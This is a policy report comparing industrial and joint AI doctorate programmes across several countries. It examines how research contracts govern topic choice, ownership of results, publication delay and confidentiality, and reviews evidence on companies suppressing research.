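Universities often negotiate the laboratory's charge from a weak position. Caine and Drach-Temam (2025), in *Amplifier la recherche partenariale public-privé*, report that some institutions struggle to justify the full cost of their research. Their researchers may not know the full cost, or the company may not see why it should pay for supervision and infrastructure. Caine and Drach-Temam propose a common costing method and flat-rate charges for CIFRE theses, partly to limit competition between public institutions. Université PSL advises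 researchers to draw up a budget but to show it to the company only if the negotiation becomes difficult. A laboratory that charges too little gives the company a further public subsidy, on top of the grant and the tax credit.

Caine and Drach-Temam also want the government to protect the CIFRE and to let two companies, such as a manufacturer and its supplier, share one student. Patrice Caine has an interest in this advice because he is president of the ANRT and chief executive of the defence and electronics group Thales.

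### CIFRE terms at an AI developer

Meta, which develops large AI models, recruits doctoral students for its Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) laboratory in Paris. Its April advertisement, *Research Assistant (PhD)* (2026), offers three-year contracts to people with a master's degree who will enrol at a partner institution. Academics at that institution and FAIR scientists jointly supervise each student. An earlier advertisement, *AI Research Assistant (PhD)*, lists PSL, Sorbonne University and the public research bodies Inria and CNRS as examples of partners. Meta does not name the CIFRE in either advertisement, but the contract length, entry requirement and joint supervision all match it.

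FAIR was still recruiting in April 2026, when Meta posted the newer advertisement. FAIR fills places throughout the year and encourages candidates to apply early.

Meta says it expects the research from both partners to be open science and open source, which would let other researchers check a student's results and reuse the code. But Meta states this expectation in a job advertisement, and its contract with the university determines what the student may publish. The fields offered include large language models, speech processing and computational neuroscience. Safety is not listed, though a student working on language models could choose a safety question.

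The academic supervisor is the main check on Meta's influence over a FAIR student, so it is important that the supervisor has no post at Meta.

Some CIFRE topics are closer to a product. ISIR, a robotics and AI laboratory at Sorbonne University, offered a thesis with the online advertising company Criteo on self-improving AI agents for recommendation, to start in January 2026. Criteo makes money by showing shoppers products they may buy, so it has an obvious use for the results. An agent that changes its own behaviour also raises safety questions, such as whether it will keep doing what its makers intended. Whether the thesis addresses these questions depends on what the partners agree.

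France also has a public-sector version, the COFRA, which began in 2022 and became permanent in 2025. A state body, such as a ministry, prefecture or independent regulator, takes the company's place but receives no subsidy or tax credit. Université PSL advises state bodies to budget about €150,000 over three years. USPN's guidance requires an admissions panel that excludes both the thesis director and the state body's supervisor. A regulator could use a COFRA to train someone in AI evaluation without an AI developer employing them.

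### Foundation money in Sweden

Sweden's main programme is the Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software Program, or WASP. The Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation started it in 2015 with 1.8 billion kronor, and the budget has since grown to 6.5 billion kronor until 2031, according to WASP. Linköping University hosts the programme. Four other universities are full partners, and three more take part through research groups. WASP aims to graduate 600 PhDs and, as a separate target, at least 150 industrial PhDs.

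All the students belong to one national graduate school. Academic students work full time at a university. Industrial students are company employees who divide their time between the company and a university. Affiliated students have funding from elsewhere but can use everything the school offers. All three groups take courses at several universities, attend a summer school and go on study visits abroad together. Industrial students therefore get to know researchers who have no tie to their employer, which a CIFRE does not guarantee. Academic students also meet people from companies that may later hire them.

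Companies help run WASP, though they do not supply its main budget. Their representatives sit on the board with senior managers from the five partner universities, and the programme's stated vision is research and skills "for the benefit of Swedish industry".

Foundation money means a student does not have to depend on a single employer's annual budget, but this foundation has its own stake in Swedish industry. It is the largest shareholder in Investor, a holding company with major stakes in Ericsson, Saab, ABB and AstraZeneca. All four are among the seven companies with the most industrial students in WASP. The others are Scania, the Volvo companies and Zenseact, which develops software for self-driving cars.

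The seven use AI in telephone networks, aircraft, lorries and drug research, and none is known for building large general-purpose models. A WASP student is therefore less likely than a student at FAIR to work for a company that builds them.

Companies and universities propose industrial topics together, and WASP chooses among the proposals. In its 2025 call for up to 15 industrial projects, WASP asked for work on fundamental problems and ruled out projects that only developed an application. The criteria included scientific quality, industrial relevance and the qualifications of the candidate and both supervisors. Each company supervisor could submit only one application. A CIFRE proposal must also pass a scientific assessment, but WASP's explicit demand for fundamental research gives the university a stronger argument against a topic that is really product development.

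WASP also reduces dependence on companies for compute. The foundation donated the money for Berzelius, a supercomputer at Linköping that supports the programme's research, and students can use it without asking an AI developer.

WASP names the safety of AI algorithms as one of its main research questions, and its software researchers study how to test whether an autonomous system is safe enough to use. Olov Andersson, who finished his doctorate in 2020, wrote his thesis on how autonomous robots can make safe decisions in real time. Companies that make vehicles and robots need answers to such questions before they can sell their products, so they have a commercial reason to support this kind of safety research. They have less reason to study harms to people other than their customers.

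### Universities first: Finland, the United Kingdom and Canada

In Finland's AI-DOC pilot, universities recruited the students before companies joined their projects. In other fields, companies' needs often determine the projects from the start, says Arno Solin, the director. The education ministry has funded the pilot since 2024. It has 100 students at ten universities, chosen from about 3,500 applicants, according to Aalto University's *Doctoral pilot programme produces the best experts in artificial intelligence*. After a little more than a year, about 60% of the students had some collaboration with a company, from a mentor to joint research.

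A partner can still influence a thesis under this arrangement. The city of Espoo helped prepare the research plan for Lucy Truong's doctorate on language models in multilingual customer service. Truong had worked for the city and written her master's thesis with the city on the same subject. Espoo wants to know, among other things, whether residents trust information from new channels, which is a useful safety question. Truong says she could not do the research as a city employee.

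The prospect of a job also remains. A manager at ABB, which takes part in AI-DOC, calls the students "potential future employees". Most of them come from abroad and hope to work in Finland, so they have reason to stay on good terms with companies there. Bringing the company in later protects the choice of topic better than it protects the student's willingness to publish unfavourable results.

The United Kingdom trains groups of students in centres for doctoral training. UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, gives one or more universities enough money for several annual intakes. In 2023 it announced £117 million for 12 centres in AI. Students usually take four years and share courses with the rest of their intake. Companies and public bodies can add money, placements and co-supervisors, but students normally receive a stipend through the university rather than a company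 salary. In centres that begin with courses, students can compare supervisors and topics before they choose.

Canada built its system around research institutes. Mila in Montreal grew out of Yoshua Bengio's group at the Université de Montréal and has a cooperation agreement with WASP. Its students enrol at a partner university, such as the Université de Montréal or McGill, and have a supervisor who belongs to Mila. The Vector Institute in Toronto also works through professors at existing universities and does not grant doctorates itself. The federal government supports both institutes through its national AI strategy, and provincial governments and companies add money.

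A company that sponsors an institute gets events, contacts and a chance to recruit, but it does not usually employ individual doctoral students. If it leaves, the institute loses part of its budget, but the students keep their supervisors and topics. This spreads dependence on the company over many people. It may also make the company's influence harder to trace, because no single thesis carries the company's name.

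### Company employees in Singapore

Singapore's Industrial Postgraduate Programme resembles the CIFRE. A company employs the student, a university grants the degree, and the Economic Development Board, the state agency that promotes investment, supports the training.

In Singapore, for example, students on a 2019 programme were full-time SenseTime employees while studying full time for a doctorate at Nanyang Technological University. Candidates applied to the university and the company at the same time. Those accepted worked on SenseTime's research projects in deep learning and computer vision, with a supervisor from each side. The programme paid their fees for four years and gave them S$5,000 a month. Only Singapore citizens and permanent residents could apply, which fits the government's aim of training a local workforce.

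SenseTime's products included face recognition, which has well-known privacy risks. A student there could turn to a university supervisor, but the terms assigned students to the company's projects from the start. A CIFRE at least requires the public laboratory to help write the research programme.

The National University of Singapore later agreed with Microsoft Research Asia, the company's research arm in the region, to supervise doctoral students jointly for five years, with support from the same state programme, as Tech Edition's *NUS partners with Microsoft Research Asia to advance AI research* reports. The research areas are healthcare, societal applications of AI, spatial intelligence and data-intensive computing, with no separate area for safety. Microsoft sells AI systems, so Singapore is using public support to bring students into a large developer's research. The head of the Economic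 Development Board described the benefits as experience for local students, a stronger supply of skilled people and more competitive companies.

### Looser ties in the United States

American universities admit their doctoral students and usually pay them, either from a professor's research grants or in return for teaching. Companies add to this arrangement without taking it over.

A company fellowship pays a student's stipend, and sometimes fees, for a year or more. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have offered them. The student stays at the university and keeps the same supervisor, so the company has little control over daily work. But the company chooses the winners partly based on their research plans, so it can influence which research gets funded.

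Internships give companies more control for a shorter time. For about three months, the student is an employee and works on the company's problem with its data and compute. The results can become a thesis chapter if the company allows publication. For a student researching large models, an internship may be the only chance to see how a developer trains one. It also lets the company assess the student as a possible hire.

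Some professors work for a university and a company at the same time. Yann LeCun kept his chair at New York University when he became head of Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013. Geoffrey Hinton divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google for a decade, and also helped found the Vector Institute. In 2018 Facebook put Luke Zettlemoyer of the University of Washington and Jessica Hodgins of Carnegie Mellon University in charge of new laboratories near their campuses, and both kept their university posts. Luo Jianlan similarly teaches at the Shanghai Innovation Institute and works for AgiBot.

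Universities accept these arrangements partly because they might otherwise lose the professor altogether. Students gain a supervisor who knows what large laboratories are doing and can sometimes get them compute. But the professor has less time for them and draws a salary from a company that the students' results may affect.

This tie can compromise a student's independence more than an industrial doctorate does. A CIFRE student has separate, openly identified company and academic supervisors, whereas a student whose professor works for a developer may have one person in both roles. That student might have no contract with the company, in which case funding records would not show the connection, and readers of a paper would learn of it only if the professor listed both affiliations. A second supervisor without ties to the company would restore some of the separation built into the French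 scheme.

Companies also sponsor whole laboratories. In 2017 IBM agreed to spend $240 million over ten years on a joint AI laboratory with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which IBM and MIT researchers develop projects together. Students in these laboratories remain university researchers, but the sponsor helps decide which projects receive money.

The United States has no national scheme, so each university and company negotiates its own terms. Students can avoid company money, which is harder in a programme that starts with an employment contract. Outsiders who want to compare the terms have no equivalent of the ANRT to ask.

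### The programmes compared

The table compares these programmes with the main Chinese and South Korean ones. It shows who normally proposes or approves a topic in each, though a supervisor may have more or less influence in practice.

| Programme | Student's employer | Main funder | Who chooses the topic | Who grants the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFRE, France | Company | State, through a subsidy and tax credit, with the company | Company and public laboratory together | University |
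| WASP academic students, Sweden | University | Wallenberg foundation | University researchers within WASP's fields | University |
| WASP industrial students, Sweden | Company | Wallenberg foundation, with the company | Company and university propose, WASP selects | University |
| AI-DOC, Finland | Usually the university | Education ministry | Student and academic supervisor, sometimes with a partner | University |
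| Centres for doctoral training, UK | Usually none; student has a stipend | UK Research and Innovation | Student and supervisors, sometimes with a partner | University |
| Mila and Vector, Canada | Usually none or the university | Federal and provincial governments, with company sponsors | Student and professor | Partner university |
| Industrial Postgraduate Programme, Singapore | Company | Company and Economic Development Board | Company, with a university supervisor | University |
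| Fellowships and sponsored laboratories, US | Usually the university | Research grants and university funds, with company money | Student and professor; a sponsor may help select projects | University |
| Engineer training reform, China | Usually none; student has a company placement | Government and companies | Companies supply most of the problems | University |
| Shanghai Innovation Institute, China | Usually none | National and city government, with company money | Student and supervisor; the student may change either | Home university |
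| Joint doctorates at state-backed laboratories, China | Usually none | Government | Laboratory, often from state research tasks | Partner university |
| Generative AI consortium under Elice, South Korea | Usually none; some secondments to Elice from 2027 | Ministry of Science and ICT | Consortium, with Elice in the lead | Partner university |

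## Who chooses the research topic, and who can delay publication?

A company and a university usually settle both questions in a contract before a joint doctorate or research project begins. UKRI's *Protecting your intellectual property*, advice from Britain's main public research funder, lists the minimum such a contract should cover, including each partner's responsibilities, intellectual property, publication, confidentiality and termination. The student does not usually sign this contract, but separately promises to keep the company's information confidential.

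Most signed contracts are private, but governments and universities publish templates. The UK government's Lambert Toolkit contains eleven model agreements, with guidance in *University and business collaboration agreements* (2018). In March 2026, France's research ministry (MESR) published *Modèle CONTRAT DE COLLABORATION DE RECHERCHE*, a template with optional wording for CIFRE doctorates. Université Paris Nanterre has its own template, *CONTRAT DE COLLABORATION DE RECHERCHE DANS LE CADRE DE LA CIFRE*. Partners can change any of this wording, so the templates are evidence of what companies and universities consider normal, but not of what a particular AI developer has signed.

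### Topic and ownership

The Lambert agreements define the research topic in a schedule called the project plan. The guidance calls it "the cornerstone of the Agreements" because it determines the tasks and what each partner must supply. The partners also choose whether a university researcher or the company's supervisor directs the work.

The partners in a CIFRE set the topic together, and under the French ministry's template, the thesis director advises them. At Paris Nanterre, the laboratory and the employer must both agree to any major change of direction. This protects a student whose employer wants to move her to product development. It also means a student who finds a more important topic needs the company's consent to pursue it.

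The Lambert agreements generally give a company more rights over the results when it contributes more:

| Lambert agreement | Who owns the results | Can the university publish? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | University, with a licence for the company | Yes, after review |
| 4 | Company | Yes, after review |
| 4A | Each partner owns certain results | Yes, after review |
| 5 | Company | No |

Agreement 5, a standard government template, is meant for research that a company commissions at the full market rate. A developer could therefore use it to pay a university to test its model and keep the findings private.

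The definitions in *Model Collaboration Agreement 4A* (2018) favour a developer whose model is the subject of the research, although the agreement looks more balanced. One suggested definition gives the company all results "directly related to the composition, characteristics, manufacture, development, enhancement or use" of what it contributed. If the company contributed a model, it would own almost anything a student learns about how that model behaves.

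The French ministry recommends equal joint ownership of the results and lets both partners use them freely in their own research. But minor corrections to a company's existing software belong to the company, even if the student writes them. A companion template, MESR's second *Modèle CONTRAT DE COLLABORATION DE RECHERCHE* (2026), transfers the university's results to the company for a price.

### Publication review and confidentiality

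Under Agreement 4A, the university must send details of any company-owned result to the company before submitting a paper that includes it. The partners choose a notice period of 30, 60 or 90 days, and the company has 15 or 30 days to object. If it does not object in that time, the university can normally publish.

A company that objects can delay the paper for an agreed number of months while it seeks a patent or similar protection. It can also block publication of confidential results that it cannot patent or has chosen not to patent, and the clause sets no end date for this ban.

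The Lambert guidance suggests delays of one month to a year, or possibly longer. It says that copyright in software doesn't justify a delay, because it needs no registration, but accepts that a company may have good reason to keep know-how secret indefinitely. Agreement 4A's definition of know-how includes "the results of experiments, tests and trials". A safety evaluation of a model is a set of test results, so it could easily count as know-how that a company may keep secret indefinitely.

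The French templates require the other partner's written consent to any publication during the contract and for six months afterwards. A partner that does not reply within two months is treated as having consented. The partner may remove details that would harm commercial use of the results, but not if this damages the paper's scientific value. The ministry's template allows a delay of up to 18 months if the results need patent or similar protection. Paris Nanterre's allows a delay of up to six months, for patents or other reasons.

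In notes accompanying its template, MESR warns companies that a judge could penalise them for abusing their veto. It adds that confidentiality should not stop researchers from publishing company information that readers need to understand the results. Partners can delete these notes before signing, so the final contract might contain no such promise to researchers.

Confidentiality duties often outlast the research. The French ministry suggests five years after the contract ends, and Ille-et-Vilaine, a local authority in Brittany, used ten years in one research agreement. Agreement 4A offers a choice of three to ten years after the project, or no limit. It lets a partner disclose confidential information when a law, court or regulator requires it, but has no exception for a researcher who wants to warn the public on her own initiative. Whistleblowing laws may protect an employee in that position,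 but a student without an employment contract may not qualify.

Paris Nanterre also has both partners promise to avoid any communication likely to harm the other's reputation. The clause does not exempt accurate research. A university could argue that the separate protection for a paper's scientific value takes priority, but an employer would have a reason to object to any paper reporting a serious fault in its product.

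### The thesis

A doctoral student needs to submit and defend a thesis even if the company objects to a paper. Some contracts let the company review both the thesis and the paper. For example, the UK National Nuclear Laboratory's *Studentship Agreement Template* (2022) includes "thesis, examination, dissertation" in its definition of publication.

The Lambert guidance offers two optional thesis clauses. The more generous one lets the student submit a thesis based on the company's information and the project's results, but the company can require external examiners, and anyone who later reads the thesis in the library, to sign a confidentiality agreement. The stricter one requires the company's written consent before the student can include its information or any result it owns, so a company could keep the main finding out of a thesis about its model.

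French contracts protect the student's degree more firmly. Under the ministry's template, the publication rules cannot prevent a thesis defence, but the university must hold it behind closed doors whenever confidentiality requires. The student can then graduate while the finding stays confidential.

### Access and termination

The Lambert agreements require a company to supply a model or dataset only if the project plan lists it, and they allow the university to use what it receives only for the project. A student with access to a developer's model therefore cannot run unrelated safety tests on it. If the plan lists only "the model", she might also lack the earlier versions, training data or user records she needs to explain a fault.

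Companies can often end joint research early. An optional clause in Agreement 4A lets the company end the project with three months' notice, without giving a reason. The company must still pay for completed work and for costs the university cannot cancel. The university keeps its right to publish and its duty of confidentiality. At Paris Nanterre, the agreement ends immediately if the student's employment ends, so an employer that dismissed a CIFRE student would also end the joint research.

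The French ministry gives universities some protection against financial pressure. The company cannot reduce its payment if it is dissatisfied with the work, or make payments conditional on its approval of interim reports.

### An invented example

*The people, company and events in this example are invented.*

Leila is a doctoral student at an English university. An AI developer co-supervises her and has supplied an unreleased language model for her project, which studies how well the model follows instructions in long conversations. After a year, she finds that the model stops refusing to help with cyberattacks once a conversation becomes long enough.

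The partners signed Agreement 4A for three years. They chose 60 days' notice of publication, 30 days for objections, a maximum delay of 12 months and quarterly reports. They also included the more generous thesis clause and the developer's right to leave.

| Term | What the developer can do | What the university can do | What Leila can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Refuse to add a wider safety study | Propose a change to the project plan | Finish the tests already in the plan |
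| Ownership | Claim the finding, because it concerns its model | Claim her general testing method | Use the finding in later research, but keep it confidential |
| Publication review | Delay or block the paper | Publish if the developer does not object in time | Write the paper and wait for the review |
| Confidentiality | Stop the university telling outsiders | Disclose the fault if a law, court or regulator requires it | Discuss it in university seminars until the developer objects |
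| Thesis | Require outside readers to sign confidentiality agreements | Examine the thesis and restrict library access | Include the finding and graduate |
| Access | Withhold model versions that the plan does not list | Request them, but not demand them | Test the supplied version for the project |
| Termination | Leave with three months' notice | Keep its publication rights | Look for another model and perhaps other funding |

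The developer will learn of the fault through a quarterly report, if Leila has not already mentioned it. This gives its engineers time to fix the model before anyone else knows. But the publication clauses do not require them to fix it, or to warn users if the company releases the model with the fault.

Suppose the university sends Leila's draft to the developer immediately. If the developer doesn't respond, Leila can submit the paper after 60 days. If the developer wants to patent a filter that corrects the fault, it can object on the thirtieth day and delay her for another 12 months, for a total of about 13 months.

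The developer could also block the paper indefinitely by arguing that the fault is confidential and can't be patented. If the contract limits confidentiality to five years after the project, the university could argue that the ban expires then, seven years after Leila's discovery. She could speak sooner if an outsider found and published the same fault, because it would no longer be secret.

The French templates would produce different delays. This table assumes that Leila has a 36-month CIFRE and asks for consent after 12 months:

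| Contract | Developer does not reply | Developer seeks a patent | Developer refuses consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement 4A, with the periods above | 2 months | About 13 months | No fixed end |
| French ministry template | 2 months | Up to 18 months | Up to 30 months |
| Paris Nanterre template | 2 months | Up to 6 months | Up to 30 months |

The 30 months are the remaining two years of the contract plus the six months in which the university still needs consent. A judge might end an abusive refusal earlier, but few students would want to wait for a court case. Even after 30 months, Leila might have to leave out information the developer gave her in confidence.

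Leila's best chance of publishing early may be to separate the method from the finding. If the university owns her method for testing long conversations, she could publish results from trying it on models that anyone can download. Other researchers could then use the method to test the developer's model once that model was public.

### How often companies delay or suppress research

The best evidence on actual restrictions comes from a survey of German academics that was not about AI. *Delay and secrecy*, a January 2011 working paper by Czarnitzki, Grimpe and Toole, uses answers from 1,060 researchers with doctorates at universities and non-profit research institutes. The Centre for European Economic Research surveyed them online in 2008 and asked whether outside funding had delayed publication of their research or led to a partial or complete ban on publishing it.

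Among researchers with industry sponsors, 41% reported a partial or complete ban, compared with 7% of those with other outside sponsors. Czarnitzki and colleagues then compared researchers by the share of their outside funding that came from industry, controlling for characteristics such as field, institution and publication record. A 10% increase in that share raised the probability of delay or secrecy by 4.4 percentage points, from about 25% to 30% for an average researcher.

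Academics who mind secrecy less may be more willing to take company money, which could explain some of this difference. Czarnitzki and colleagues addressed this by modelling who obtained outside funding, using age and gender as characteristics that predicted funding but did not affect secrecy. They also used a statistical method intended to remove the influence of traits the survey did not record. The relationship remained, and they kept their conclusion in the later peer-reviewed version, *Delay and Secrecy*.

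These methods strengthen the evidence for a funding effect but do not prove one. If senior professors are better able to refuse a ban, for example, age would affect secrecy directly, although the researchers found no significant sign of this. The survey also asked about all outside sponsors together, so someone with both company and military funding could have reported a ban that the military imposed.

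Earlier surveys, which Czarnitzki and colleagues summarise, suggest that restrictive contract terms are common:

- Cohen and colleagues found in 1998 that 53% of American university-industry research centres let companies delay publication, and 35% let them delete information.
- Goddard and Isabelle studied 130 French public laboratories in 2006. They found that 55% accepted clauses allowing delay and 53% accepted clauses allowing companies to suppress information.
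- Thursby and Thursby surveyed 112 companies that licensed university technology. The companies reported in 2007 that 90% of their university contracts included delay clauses.

A company may never use a clause in its contract, so these figures don't show how often companies held back a paper. Blumenthal and colleagues came closer to measuring actual practice in 1996, when 58% of 210 life science companies said they typically required researchers to keep information confidential for more than six months. Not every study found a link between industry funding and secrecy. In 2007, Walsh and colleagues found that industry funding made no difference to whether biomedical researchers shared materials when colleagues requested them.

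Restrictions on publication could be looser or tighter in AI than in these fields. Many AI researchers post papers online within days of finishing them, and patents matter less in AI than in drug development, so companies have less reason to delay a paper while they apply for one. But AI developers depend heavily on trade secrets, which are the usual justification for banning publication indefinitely.

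### How developers review their own researchers' papers

Researchers employed by a developer have no university to negotiate publication terms for them. Their employer normally owns the results and can require approval for every paper. Interns and industrial doctoral students may need the same approval while they work at the company.

Google introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" in 2020. In December of that year, Reuters reported from internal documents and interviews that researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying subjects such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, managers asked authors not to present Google's technology negatively. One manager asked for a "positive tone" in a paper on recommendation systems, but added that the authors should not hide real problems.

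The best-known dispute began shortly before that report. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and environmental costs. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google responded that it accepted her resignation. She said Google had fired her.

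Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper for review only a day before the deadline, although reviewers normally needed two weeks. He also said it ignored recent work on reducing the harms it described. The paper appeared at a conference in March 2021. Two of its authors worked at the University of Washington, so Google could not have stopped publication by controlling its own staff. In February 2021, Google promised its researchers a clearer process, in which most papers would need no extra checks.

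At Google DeepMind, the dispute has been more about competition. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing current and former researchers, that the company had tightened its review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. Some of the researchers said it was reluctant to publish results that helped competitors or made Gemini look worse than its rivals. They also said it had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation.

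A person close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocks papers about security weaknesses. The person said the company regularly publishes such work after giving the affected developer time to fix the problem, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both accounts could be true, because a company can publish a lot of research and still hold back the few papers most useful to its competitors or critics.

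OpenAI faced a similar complaint about its economic research in late 2025. WIRED, quoted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, reported that four people familiar with the matter said the company had become more reluctant to publish findings about AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this contributed to the departure of at least two researchers. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that in his farewell message he described a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

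OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to include AI's effects on society. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* summarises the report as saying that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had urged the company to act as a responsible leader and take responsibility for outcomes. The complaint was about which findings the economists could publish, and hiring more of them does not answer it. But the allegation depends mainly on anonymous sources speaking to one publication, and later articles repeat that report without adding independent evidence.

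Cunningham now studies AI capabilities and evaluation methods at METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. His new employer does not sell the systems he studies, but it still needs developers' cooperation to examine unreleased models.

The accounts from Google and OpenAI are good evidence that company interests can be a factor in publication decisions. We can't determine from them how often this happens, because no developer publishes how many papers it rejects or why. Researchers may also drop a project before review if they expect the company to block it.

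### Why a company might reasonably want a review

UIDP, a membership body for American universities and companies, explains the company's position in its guidance on publication clauses. A researcher's paper may include confidential information that the company supplied for another purpose, so the company needs a chance to remove it. Publishing too early can also prevent the company from getting a patent, because in most countries an invention must be new when someone applies. Without some protection, a developer might refuse to share an unreleased model with a university.

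Users' privacy is another good reason to let the developer review a paper before publication. People tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, and a paper that quotes real conversations could identify someone even if it leaves out their name. The developer may know about details in its records that an outside researcher would miss.

Safety research can also help attackers. If Leila published the exact conversation that broke the model's safeguards, criminals could copy it before the developer fixed the fault. Security researchers who find a weakness in ordinary software commonly give its maker about 90 days before they publish. A developer might need longer to retrain a model, but that would rarely justify an indefinite ban on publication. Leila could also report the type of fault and how often it occurred without the wording that triggered it.

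The templates are poorly designed for this kind of delay. They let a company hold back a paper to protect a patent or a trade secret, but they don't tie the delay to how long users remain at risk. A developer could therefore suppress Leila's finding long after fixing the fault. Under the French ministry's template, a developer that wanted only three months to repair its model would have no clause for this, and would have to refuse consent or present the delay as protecting intellectual property.

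## What have the joint programmes produced?

Joint programmes have produced thousands of graduates, many papers and patents, and a few new companies. Most of the figures come from the programmes themselves and include no comparison with similar people or companies that did not take part. It is therefore impossible to tell how many graduates would have found the same jobs or written the same papers after an ordinary degree.

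The best evidence with comparison groups comes from Denmark, where people with industrial doctorates earn more on average than people with conventional ones, apparently because more of them work for companies.

### The programmes' own figures

Zou reports the results of China's engineer training reform, and Yang reports the results of the Shanghai Innovation Institute's first year. Sweden's WASP has published an account of its first ten years. Since 2014, Taiwan's education ministry has run a joint doctorate in which students spend two years on university courses and two years in a company. Yen, Fan and colleagues collected the doctorate's results in *Revolutionize Ph.D. Training in Academia-industry Collaboration* (2021).

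| Programme | Date | Students | Graduates | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer training reform, China | December 2025 | Nearly 26,000 enrolled | Over 2,000 with master's degrees | Over 2,500 "innovation results"; more than 60 degrees for practical results |
| Shanghai Innovation Institute, China | September 2025 | Nearly 800, including 261 admitted for 2026 | None reported | 10 start-ups |
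| WASP, Sweden | April 2025 | Over 740 admitted | Over 180 with doctorates | 2,242 publications from 2016 to 2023 |
| Joint doctorate, Taiwan | 2021 | 464 | 22 | 212 journal papers and 55 patent applications |

All four programmes were still growing, and many of their students had started too recently to finish, so the small numbers of graduates do not mean that most students dropped out. WASP's 180 graduates measure its progress towards its target of 600 doctorates better than they measure its completion rate.

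Only the Shanghai institute and WASP specialise in AI and closely related fields. The Taiwanese scheme also includes green energy, agriculture and defence.

### Where the graduates went

In July 2025 China's education ministry said that around 71% of the first master's graduates of the engineer training reform had found jobs in "program-related enterprises", according to Zhao. In December the ministry's Wu Gang said that over 81% of them had chosen to remain with "key enterprises in their field", as Zou reports.

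The December wording seems broader because it could cover graduates who joined leading companies in their field that had no part in the programme. Some graduates may also have found jobs between July and December. The ministry has not explained the difference, so the two figures are not good evidence of a ten-point rise, which would be roughly 200 graduates in a group of about 2,100.

In both figures, most graduates went to companies connected to their training. Companies encouraged this by making direct job offers, waiving probation periods and recognising seniority. Zhang Baichuan, who developed the drilling-fluid additive at Sinopec, now works at the Sinopec institute where he trained. He may be the best person for the job, but a graduate with such an offer has less reason to look elsewhere.

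Most doctoral graduates of Sweden's WASP programme work in industry after graduating, and most stay in the country. Those who left have found jobs at companies including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon Robotics. A smaller group stayed in research. Since 2020, 28 graduates have received postdoctoral scholarships from WASP and the Wallenberg foundation, and others have found postdoctoral funding elsewhere.

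Taiwan's first graduates took more varied paths. Of the 22 whom Yen and colleagues surveyed, half had jobs, 23% were postdoctoral researchers and 18% were doing military service. Six worked for a company that had taken part in their programme. Although the scheme aimed to draw students towards industry, 63% of the graduates planned to enter academia.

All but one of the 22 people surveyed said the scheme had helped them start their careers. But they could not know how they would have done after a conventional doctorate, and some of the researchers who ran the survey help manage the scheme for the ministry.

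### Papers, products and new companies

WASP's 2,242 publications come from the whole programme, including professors and postdoctoral researchers as well as doctoral students, and the count includes the students' theses. WASP has recruited 75 researchers from abroad and funded research groups for many of them, so some of the output comes from hiring established scientists. A quarter of the publications had a co-author from industry.

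WASP also reports products and methods that companies can use. One of its research groups worked with the chip company Nvidia and two Swedish partners to train GPT-SW3, which WASP calls the first large language model for the Nordic languages. Zenseact, the driving-software company, is adding methods from its doctoral students' research to the simulations it uses to test its software, which directly benefits safety.

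WASP presents three start-ups as success stories, but only one began as a doctoral project. FleetMQ, founded in 2021, develops software that sends data between vehicles with very little delay. Its prototype came from a student's research, and the company had not yet launched a product when WASP described it. The other two, Motorica and RiACT, grew mainly from the work of academics WASP had recruited. They are evidence that research funding can lead to companies, but weaker evidence that doctoral training can.

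Yang reports that staff and students at the Shanghai Innovation Institute founded ten start-ups in its first year, which attracted nearly 500 million yuan (about $70 million) in investment. This is separate from the companies' funding for the institute. One team's project, LIMO, was downloaded over 100,000 times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The institute had been open for only a year, so these results probably reflect the people it selected more than what it taught them. Some founders were experienced academics. The amount invested in a start-up also reflects what investors expect it to earn, and many young companies fail after raising money.

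For the Chinese engineering reform, by contrast, officials gave a large total but little detail. They counted more than 2,500 innovation results from just over 2,000 graduates but did not define what counted as a result. A result could be a new coating for a gas turbine, such as the one Lu Yang developed at Tsinghua University, or a small improvement to an existing process.

### Danish industrial doctorates

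The Danish programme is much like the French CIFRE, with the state paying about 30% to 50% of the student's salary. The student splits three years equally between the company and a university, and may not work on the company's other projects. Denmark keeps detailed national records of education, jobs and income, so researchers can follow graduates for years and compare them with similar people.

In *Analysis of the Industrial PhD Programme* (2011), Kuhn compared the 2006 wages of 430 people who had industrial doctorates with those of people who had conventional doctorates and of university graduates without doctorates. Kuhn matched each industrial PhD holder with ten graduates without doctorates who had studied the same field and were, where possible, of the same sex and of similar age and origin.

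Among people who had finished their degrees, Kuhn found that those with industrial doctorates earned about 7% to 10% more than either comparison group, after accounting for characteristics such as age. Before these adjustments, people in the industrial programme earned about 10% less than those with or studying for conventional doctorates, but that comparison was misleading because they were almost eight years younger on average and some were still students.

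A later evaluation explains much of this advantage. For the Danish Agency for Science, Technology and Innovation's *The Effect of the Industrial PhD Programme on Employment and Income* (2012), the consultancy Oxford Research followed about 700 graduates. Denmark's statistics office matched each one with a conventional PhD of the same sex, research field and amount of work experience before the doctorate. The results for 2010 were:

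| Outcome | Industrial doctorate | Conventional doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual income | DKK 636,158 | DKK 597,380 |
| Average annual income in the private sector | DKK 674,922 | DKK 700,582 |
| Share working in the private sector | Nearly 80% | Just under 50% |
| Share in management | 8% | 5% |
| Share in jobs requiring the highest level of knowledge | 85% | 90% |

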